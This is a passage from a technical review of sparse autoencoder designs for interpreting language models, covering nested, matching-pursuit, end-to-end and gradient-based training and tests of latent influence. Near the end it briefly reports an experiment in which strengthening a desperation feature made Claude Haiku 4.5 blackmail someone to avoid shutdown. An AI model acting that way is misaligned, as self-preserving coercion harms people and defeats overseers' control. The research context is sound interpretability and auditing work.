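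Their alternative, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), gives each latent a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, reverses the signs, and multiplies by a scaling factor. It then replaces the results with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and these are the latents' strengths. With a scaling factor of 1, squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 give strengths of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while 0.1, 2 and 3 give 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore varies with how many prototypes are nearby. If the three concepts in a line each have a prototype, an activation at 2 has squared distances of 1, 0 and 1, so only the middle latent is active.

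SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They also scored 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the best scores across ten image classes and perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that all these concepts exclude one another. A language model's activation usually contains many features at once, and measuring distance can then prevent an SAE from separating them. Take the blue square from the colour-and-shape case, with activation u + v, and suppose SpaDE has prototypes at u, v and u + v. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 0, so only the merged latent is active. Hindupur and colleagues argue that no SAE is best for every purpose, and that designers should start from what they know about how a model arranges its concepts.

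### Nested dictionaries

An ordinary SAE has one flat list of latents, and the whole list shares the work of reconstruction. That makes absorption possible, since a general latent can stay off whenever a more specific one covers for it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the assumption of a flat list. They order the latents and require the first few thousand to rebuild the activation alone, then a longer stretch of the list, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is

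loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the shortest stretch of latents and x̂ₙ uses all of them. In their main experiment the stretches had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later. If the "starts with S" latent stays off on the word "short", every reconstruction that excludes the "short" latent lacks the S direction. If that direction has strength 1, its absence adds 1 to the squared error of each of those reconstructions. The "short" latent can therefore no longer supply the S direction in place of the "starts with S" latent without increasing the error.

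On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Its decoder directions were also less similar to one another, which suggests less merging. It explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept both the general latent and the specific one.

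Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption, and the cause is clear. Some of the other evidence for them is weaker than it looked in 2025. They had clear leads on two tests, removing gender bias from a classifier and removing one category without harming others, but Chanin later recommended against using either. Their rankings on artificial data with known features also conflict. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

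The nested loss also builds in an assumption about which features are general. A short stretch of latents favours separate attributes over combinations, for the same reason that a small dictionary does. This is an improvement if the model computes with colours and shapes, but if it computes with whole objects, the early latents will represent the wrong features. The researcher sets the lengths of the stretches and cannot detect this error from the loss.

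### Encoding in steps

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE whose encoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The encoder finds the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, called the residual. This avoids the assumption that an encoder can read every latent's strength at once.

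In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the ordinary encoder missed feature 2 when feature 1 was present at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. Matching pursuit first chooses feature 1 at strength 1.5, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.87). The reading for feature 2 on this residual is 0.75, so the next step finds it. With further steps, the estimated strengths approach the true values of 2 and 1.

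Costa and colleagues focused on hierarchies of concepts. Earlier work had suggested that models represent a general concept and its special cases in perpendicular directions, while special cases of the same concept can overlap. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the direction just chosen.

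They tested the design on 20 artificial concepts, 11 of them at the upper level. Three of those 11 had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs blended children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but made siblings' directions less similar than they really were. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity between siblings, and it also failed once siblings became very similar.

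On four pretrained image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Adding pursuit steps after training never made its reconstructions worse, whereas a TopK SAE's can get worse when k differs from its training value. On CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in one space, the matching-pursuit SAE learned many latents that responded to both, while ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each.

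Better reconstruction is weak evidence here because matching pursuit can achieve it by exploiting overlap between features, as it did in *SynthSAEBench*. On the image models, the matching pursuit dictionary had more overlap than those of ordinary SAEs, although the latents active together overlapped less. The main experiments used image and image-text models, and the language results are only preliminary. Costa and colleagues describe the design as a way to study one kind of structure and warn that it may be poorly suited to flat or categorical concepts.

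### The circle of weekdays

A day of the week is hard to represent with one direction, since Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A circle in a plane fits better. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) therefore allow a feature to have several dimensions, provided it can't be split into simpler features. Latitude and longitude could be split if they varied independently. Dog breeds could also be split if each had its own direction, because an animal has only one breed and the directions would never be in use together. A circle can't be split in either of these ways, however one rotates the axes.

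Engels and colleagues used an ordinary SAE but interpreted its latents in groups. If a feature is circular, several latents should cover different parts of the circle, and neighbouring latents should point in similar directions. They therefore grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of how hard a group is to break down.

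They then tested whether larger models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, an open model, answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The experiment had three steps:

1. Find the plane in which the model's activations for the seven days come closest to a circle, with day number a at (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7).
2. Replace the activation's position in that plane with the position of another day.
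3. Set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so that the model can't get the original day from elsewhere.

In the early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. When the researchers tried points all over the plane, the answer depended on the angle. They also repeated the experiment in a plane they had found by grouping SAE latents at layer 8. At that layer, changes in this plane shifted the relevant scores by 2.01, slightly less than the 2.58 achieved with a plane fitted to the prompts. At layer 6, however, the SAE plane produced a shift of 2.32, while the layer 8 plane fitted to the prompts had no useful effect.

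This is unusually good evidence that an SAE led researchers to a variable the model uses, although that variable was the plane, and no individual latent corresponds to it. Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

### Curved families of features

Many quantities vary along curves that bend through more than two dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat an activation as a sum of points on several curves or surfaces. An ordinary feature is the special case of a straight line. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and dates. When they moved an activation along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

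They distinguish three ways in which an SAE might represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole curve, and their strengths vary along it. In shattering, each latent covers its own segment of the curve. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges are active together, and no small group accounts for the curve. They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions, one of which limits the overlap between directions in the dictionary. For a curve in a plane, every pair of directions must have a cosine similarity below 1/3, which is strict for a dictionary of many thousands of directions.

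To see which of these occurs, they trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Fewer latents shattered the shapes, and more diluted them. On Llama, they compared ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, keeping only those that explained over 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a curve well took far more latents than the curve had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade.

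This could partly explain why dictionaries disagree, since one curve can be divided in many ways and training from different random starts may produce different divisions. It could also explain why steering sometimes fails, because strengthening a single latent pushes the activation off the curve.

The paper offers no new SAE to fix this. Its remedy is to find groups of latents afterwards, from which latents are active together. Raw counts are misleading, because a latent that is nearly always active coincides with everything. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

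p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. It is positive for latents that are active together on a curve and negative for latents that cover separate segments of it. A strong link of either sign indicates that the two latents belong to the same group.

In a small test with three known curves and three latents for each, these links separated the curves clearly, whereas the similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers call it a workaround because latents shared by several curves blur the groups. Grouping would partly correct for an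 SAE that cuts a curve into the wrong pieces, but it would not show which points on the curve later layers distinguish.

### Using more than one token

Ordinary SAEs treat each token's activation as unrelated to its neighbours. But a passage about plant biology stays on that subject for many tokens, while its grammar changes from word to word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) builds this difference into training by reserving 20% of the latents for lasting properties. These must reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and the remaining latents reconstruct what the first group misses.

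An extra term in the loss makes the reserved latents steady. Let zᵢ be their strengths on a token from text i, and z′ᵢ their strengths on the token before it. Training raises

exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ))

where s is cosine similarity and j runs over all the texts in the batch. The ratio is high if the latents on neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than they resemble those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the latents could satisfy the term by never changing.

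On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE. Its latents were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little or no loss on parts of speech. Steering with the reserved latents changed the topic of the model's text with less damage to its coherence.

In the smaller Pythia model, the researchers also compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. The model's activations were the same in both cases, so the change in what the SAE learned came entirely from the choice of comparison.

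In experiments that Anthropic described in June 2026, researchers went further by averaging the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of a per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the per-token latents.

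These early results suggest that the tool could be useful to auditors, who can't read thousands of latents per transcript. But researchers compute the average over a turn themselves, and no layer of the model receives it as an input. A latent that describes this average well may not correspond to any variable at a single token.

### Directions tied to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to reduce how much the learned directions vary between training runs. An ordinary SAE's directions can point anywhere, but each direction in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from such an average. The researchers reported that separate runs produced much more similar sets of directions.

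Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this result to how the runs began. Both started with the same cluster centres as their directions, so their dictionaries were identical before any training. To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start. They measured the distance between the dictionaries of two runs, where 0 means identical:

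| Design | Distance, image model | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With a shared initialization, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. In a separate experiment with random initializations, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, two ordinary SAEs had come within about 0.17 of each other, while two archetypal SAEs had come only within 0.35.

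Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the measure of similarity. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin, but activations often cluster around a point far from it. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but they are opposite once their mean of (10, 0) is subtracted. In Pythia, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean and almost zero afterwards. A method that keeps its directions near the cluster centres will therefore look more stable than it is. The figures in the table already include this correction, so the problem with the starting point doesn't depend on this flaw in the measure.

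They tested only one layer of one language model and one class of pictures, and did not try other settings. The results leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other benefits, such as directions that are easier to relate to real examples. But the design's supporters now need to show that it improves stability.

### Whether the shape is the model's own

Most of these designs do best on data that fit their assumptions. For example, SpaDE did best on separate clusters, and matching pursuit did best on a tree with perpendicular levels. Choosing between them for a language model is circular in the way the critics pointed out, because the choice requires knowing how the model arranges its features, which the SAE was supposed to reveal.

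Tests on real models don't settle the choice, because most of them compare latents with human labels, such as first letters, parts of speech or exam subjects. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) makes this standard explicit. It defines a concept as a set of data points that people group together, and learning as a match between that set and the points on which certain latents are active. By this definition, an SAE could learn "bush" perfectly from a network that has no variable for bushes.

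A better assumption about the shape of features can still reduce a known error, as when absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05. But every design here is trained only on activations, so none can distinguish between two models that use the same activations differently.

The weekday circle is the best case for assuming a richer feature shape, and the decisive evidence came from changing the activation and checking how that affected the model's answer. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. It may use the circle for something else, but the circle's shape doesn't show what that is, or whether GPT-2 uses the circle at all.

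## Training on what activations do downstream

Ordinary SAE training measures reconstruction error by the length of the error vector, whatever form the features take. A second group of redesigns measures how much the error changes the language model's output, so training draws on the later layers, as critics of SAEs had recommended.

### Weighing an error by its effect

Suppose an SAE rebuilds an activation x with a small error δ, so the later layers receive x + δ. The model's probabilities for the next token then change from p to q. Researchers usually measure such a change by the KL divergence,

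KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where i runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small error,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The matrix F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the output is to a change in each direction. Ordinary training uses ‖δ‖² instead, which treats every direction as equally important. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared the change predicted by the formula with the change measured in 11 language models. Across 99 measurements with small steps, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

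Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the effect of a change to the activations can vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on its direction.

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions. The variance is 9 along one that the later layers ignore and 1 along one that they use. The output's sensitivity is 0 along the unused direction and 4 along the used one, and the dictionary has room for only one of them. Treating the approximation as exact gives these average losses:

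| Direction kept | Variance explained | Average ‖δ‖² | Average ½δᵀFδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Used | 10% | 9 | 0 |

Ordinary training keeps the unused direction, which explains 90% of the variance, and loses everything the model uses. Training on the output keeps the other direction. If the unused direction had a little influence on the output, with sensitivity s, dropping it would add 4.5s to the loss, and training on the output would still drop it as long as s was below 0.44.

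The length of an error also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling all activations along one direction and halving the later weights that read it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This would quadruple ‖δ‖² along that direction but leave δᵀFδ the same. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls the difference between the two measures an objective-metric mismatch.

The new measure helps with some of the cases the critics constructed. In the squaring layer, replacing the neuron values 3, 2, 1 with 5, 1, 1 gives a squared error of 5 but doesn't change the output. If a model distinguishes points more finely along some stretches of a curve, F is larger there, so training would place more latents on those stretches.

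Weighting reconstruction errors by their downstream effects doesn't stop an autoencoder from merging colour and shape into one latent. Separate latents for "blue" and "square" and a single merged latent both reconstruct a blue square exactly, so the error δ is zero either way and changing its weight has no effect. The sparsity penalty is still lower for the merged latent.

### The cost of inserting an SAE

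The early studies already scored SAEs by how well a model predicts text with the reconstruction inserted. The most common summary is loss recovered, which *SAEBench* (2025) defines as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the SAE inserted, and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2, 3 and 13, the score is 10/11, or 91%, even though the SAE raised the loss by 50%.

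Like Gao and colleagues, Bushnaq has argued that this scale makes SAEs look better than they are. He proposed measuring the compute needed to train a model that predicts as poorly as the one with the SAE inserted. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because models need far more compute to improve when their loss is already low. By his measure, the best result he knew of was Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, at a tenth of the original training compute. He guessed that most SAEs would score between a hundredth and a tenth, or worse. These figures are for a single SAE, and tracing a computation through several layers may require inserting several at once.

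The conversion is rough because the right scaling curve is often hard to find. A large drop in performance undermines the claim that the dictionary accounts for most of what the model does, though the SAE can still be useful for finding interesting concepts. If an SAE captures only some of a model's features, the ones it misses may account for much of the model's skill, even when the loss rises only slightly.

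Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this kind of test into a certificate. They first collect the latents that are active on a calibration sample. They then insert an SAE restricted to those latents and use it to bound the original model's loss on new text:

model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δη

The average change is measured from the original model to the model with the full SAE inserted. η is the share of new texts that need a latent missing from the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. With a finite sample, the bound also includes a margin for chance. An SAE passes if the total is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability, which is also about 17 bits.

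On Llama 3 8B, SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of test data. The terms at layer 4 are 15.7, 10.4 and 0.2 bits, which total 26.3, compared with a total of about 7.2 at layer 30. The model's own loss is 5.3 bits, and inserting the SAE raises it to 15.7 at layer 4 but only to 6.2 at layer 30. Errors at early layers start out larger, and the later layers amplify them more. GPT-2 showed much less difference between layers. The test kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, which some SAEs may not have been designed for, so some of the early-layer damage could come from the test itself.

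The test is easy to pass. At layer 24, the SAE passes even though inserting it leaves the model's most likely next token unchanged only 47% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say they certify predictive behaviour and make no claim about what individual latents mean or cause. The network's raw coordinates would pass too, since they reproduce the activation exactly.

### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made the damage from inserting an SAE the thing that training minimises. They freeze the language model, replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and run the remaining layers. If y is the model's normal output and ŷ is its output with the SAE inserted, the loss is

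loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The sparsity penalty is still there, but nothing requires the reconstruction to resemble the original activation.

The inserted SAE might still reach the right output by a different route from the model's. Suppose the next layer has two neurons, A and B, and a later layer adds their values. On ordinary text, A carries a signal and B is always inactive. An SAE could produce a reconstruction that makes B carry the signal and leaves A inactive. The output would be the same, but anyone studying the SAE would learn about a route the model never uses.

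Braun and colleagues therefore tested a version with an extra term for each later layer. If aₖ is the original activation after layer k and âₖ is the activation with the SAE inserted, training also reduces

β · average over later layers of ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

where β sets the weight. Switching from neuron A to neuron B now raises the loss, because it changes the activations in between.

They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 Small and compared three that did similar damage to its predictions:

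| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end versions needed far fewer active latents than the ordinary SAE for the same added loss. At the same L0, they added less than 45% as much loss. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. The version also trained to match later layers' activations had automated interpretability scores no worse than the ordinary SAE's, and better ones at two of the three layers tested when the SAEs added similar loss. Training the end-to-end versions took two to three and a half times as long.

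These savings are good evidence that ordinary SAEs use many latents to represent structure that hardly affects the output. Braun and colleagues found one direction with little influence that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully but the version with later layers did not.

Because of this loophole, pure end-to-end training left activations at later layers much further from the originals than an ordinary SAE did. Two SAEs trained this way from different random starts also learned quite different latents, which means that many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. The extra terms largely fixed both problems.

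However, those terms bring back the ordinary measure of error at later layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the residual stream, so an error along an unused direction usually persists into later layers. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, dropping the unused direction would add about 9 to the squared error at every later layer that leaves that direction unchanged. With a large enough β, training would again keep the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may encourage less important features. The researcher has to choose β and can't determine the right value from the model's output, since many different computations can produce the same output.

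Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit more cheaply. Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way and then, for the last 25 million tokens, minimised

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

with α adjusted on each batch so that the two terms had equal weight. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the original. On Gemma 2 2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, though not with 20.

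Other small corrections also worked. A rank-2 adapter adjusts a weight matrix by adding the product of two very thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train than the matrix itself. Applying one to the SAE captured more than half of the improvement, and adding a small correction after the SAE captured about 60%. Combining methods helped little, so they were probably fixing the same problem. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs learn meaningful features but share an error that is easy to correct.

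If such a small adjustment removes much of the damage, a dictionary can improve a lot without learning many new concepts, so the drop in loss is weaker evidence that end-to-end training finds different features. On SAEBench, fine-tuning ReLU SAEs improved sparse probing and causal editing but made the removal of biases from classifiers worse. Chanin later found the bias-removal test unreliable, but even the improvements were measured using labels that people chose.

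### Choosing latents by gradient

Olmo and colleagues left the reconstruction loss alone and changed how an SAE chooses its latents. Where a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents, their gradient SAE keeps the k with the highest values of

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · g|

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i before the selection and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient g shows how the language model's prediction loss would change with a slight change in each entry of the activation. The added term therefore estimates how much switching the latent off would matter.

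Suppose an unused direction has strength 3 and a used one has strength 1, in keeping with the variances above. TopK with k = 1 keeps the unused one. If |dᵢ · g| is 0 for the unused direction and 0.00004 for the used one, and β is 100,000 as in the experiments, the values become 3 and 5, and the SAE keeps the used one. Each activation updates only the chosen latents, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect predictions.

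On GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs increased the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. Three people rated latents without knowing which design they came from and found the two designs about equally interpretable.

Gradient SAEs differed most from TopK SAEs in steering. The researchers added each latent's direction to activations in arbitrary contexts and measured the change in probability of the tokens that direction points to most strongly. The probability of those tokens rose more than five times as much with gradient SAEs, with less effect on other tokens. Most of the improvement came from having fewer latents with no effect. The strongest latents in the two designs were about equally strong, which suggests that gradient SAEs were not just learning unnaturally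 powerful directions.

Still, a design that selects latents for their influence should do well on a test of influence. The test also covers only immediate effects on particular tokens, and Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the advantage extends to more abstract behaviour. Unlike an ordinary encoder, the SAE uses information that the activation may not contain, because the gradient depends on which token actually comes next.

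Gradients can also miss important directions. Some experiments suggest that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output but larger changes have more. A gradient measured on a plateau would be close to zero even for a direction the model relies on.

### Predicting what a latent will do

Most researchers still use SAEs trained in the ordinary way and look for the influential latents afterwards. They often start with latents that are active when a behaviour occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this can fail.

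Suppose two parts of an activation always have the same value, and the model's output equals the second part. Changing only the first part has no effect on the output. A researcher who compared the two would still find a perfect match, and could predict that raising the first part by 1 will raise the output by 1. The same observations would fit a model whose output equals the first part instead. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed data never vary, those data can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

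Gradients provide the missing information because they are computed through the model's later layers. For an intervention that changes an activation by δ, Guo and colleagues calculated δ · g, where g is now the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and averaged it over prompts. They compared this with predictions from a linear probe on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, across tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic.

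For the selected latents, the effect calculated from gradients was typically 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient. In tests that switched off one latent at a time, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. Part of the probe's poor score comes from counting a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last position in the prompt, and many latents acted at earlier positions.

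One example used the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a standard selection method ranked highest had almost no effect, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results. However, in every combination of model and task, latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient.

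Predictions from gradients were accurate for small steps and fairly accurate when the researchers steered a latent by its highest observed strength, but at five times that strength, most were off by more than half. Picozzi's formula uses sensitivity in place of a single gradient. Across 303 ablations of SAE latents in a Pythia model, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured change in output, compared with 0.896 for activation size.

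Anthropic reported a related approach in May 2026, using features from transcoders rather than SAEs. Its researchers looked at which later features each feature strengthens or suppresses, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. Two features responded to the word "green" and promoted similar tokens, but one was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes and the other to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green".

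The connections predicted what each feature would do. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the colour-naming feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the colour-code feature did not. When it was asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing the colour-code feature made it give the code for blue.

A broader test used ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group would steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features within each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

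| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The later connections helped more than the list of tokens, but even the best score is far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers present the work as preliminary. They also applied it to a test in which an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

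An auditor could use such connections to decide which of many similar features to test. Because the connections depend on the weights of later layers, they also give information about downstream computation that the activating texts lacked. But they only describe a dictionary that has already been trained, so they can't split a merged feature into separate ones.

### Effects that vary with the context

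A feature that worked like a simple control should push the output in the same direction each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with three SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. They switched off the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. For each pair of contexts, they measured the cosine similarity between the changes. An average near 1 would mean the latent has a consistent effect.

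Such consistency was rare. Switching off a latent always removes the same direction at the SAE's own layer, scaled by how strongly the latent is active, but later layers process that change differently depending on the rest of the text.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like latents from pointer-like ones. A value-like latent represents stable information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The effects of value-like latents were more often confined to a few directions, though usually more than one. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered.

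Yet some of the pointer-like latents had a large effect on accuracy. In one task, the prompt paired sets of random words with labels, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Switching off nine latents of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while switching off nine other latents with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Switching off the targeted latents reduced accuracy more than switching off matched controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, but the difference was sometimes small. On a copying task, switching off five latents of a ReLU SAE reduced accuracy to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the controls.

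A latent with inconsistent effects is not necessarily artificial. For example, a variable meaning "copy the word that came next last time" should promote different words in different contexts. Its effects would look scattered to someone looking for a single output direction, even though the model uses the variable in the same way each time.

### Whether a large effect identifies a feature

Moving an activation far enough in almost any direction changes the output, so a large effect means little without a comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They moved activations in GPT-2 Small along the directions of SAE latents that were not active in the text and measured the KL divergence.

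Latents from all the SAE designs had larger effects than completely random directions. But completely random directions don't reflect the fact that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved activations along the difference between two of them. SAE latents had larger or smaller effects than these directions, depending on the SAE design and its L0.

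The better comparison also largely explained why SAE reconstructions had seemed to disturb the output far more than random errors of the same length. Most of the difference disappeared when the reconstructions were compared with the matched directions, though it still varied between layers.

End-to-end latents did not have stronger effects than ordinary ones, and those from pure end-to-end training had the weakest. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that end-to-end training finds functionally important features, because that training rewards the accuracy of the whole reconstruction and does not require any single latent to be powerful. Adding a latent where it doesn't belong is also a different test from removing one where it does. Still, the result shows that how well a set of latents performs together is a poor guide to the influence of each.

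*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions, which suggests that real activations contain structure the model uses. But activations assembled from SAE latents lacked the plateaus found around real ones, even when they matched statistical properties of how the latents occur. A list of active latents evidently leaves out something that affects the model's computation.

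Even a perfect measurement of sensitivity can't always identify the right directions. Suppose a model uses u and v as separate variables, and the output has sensitivity 4 to each, with no interaction between them. A step of length ε in any direction in the plane of u and v, including a blend such as (u + v)/√2, changes the output by ½ · 4 · ε², or 2ε². If the sensitivities were 1 and 9, the equal blend would have a sensitivity of 5, so a merged latent would look more important than the real variable with sensitivity 1.

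Ablation has the same weakness. In the colour-and-shape proof, one model's next layer responds to blue and square separately, while the other's has a neuron that responds only to the two together. Ablating a merged latent for blue squares turns off the relevant neurons in both models, so the effect is large in both, even though the latent matches a single variable only in the second.

Removing only blue distinguishes the two explanations by its effect on the next layer. In the first model, the neuron for squares stays active, while in the second, the neuron for blue squares becomes inactive and no other neuron activates in its place. Removing the merged latent doesn't distinguish them, because it should matter under both explanations.

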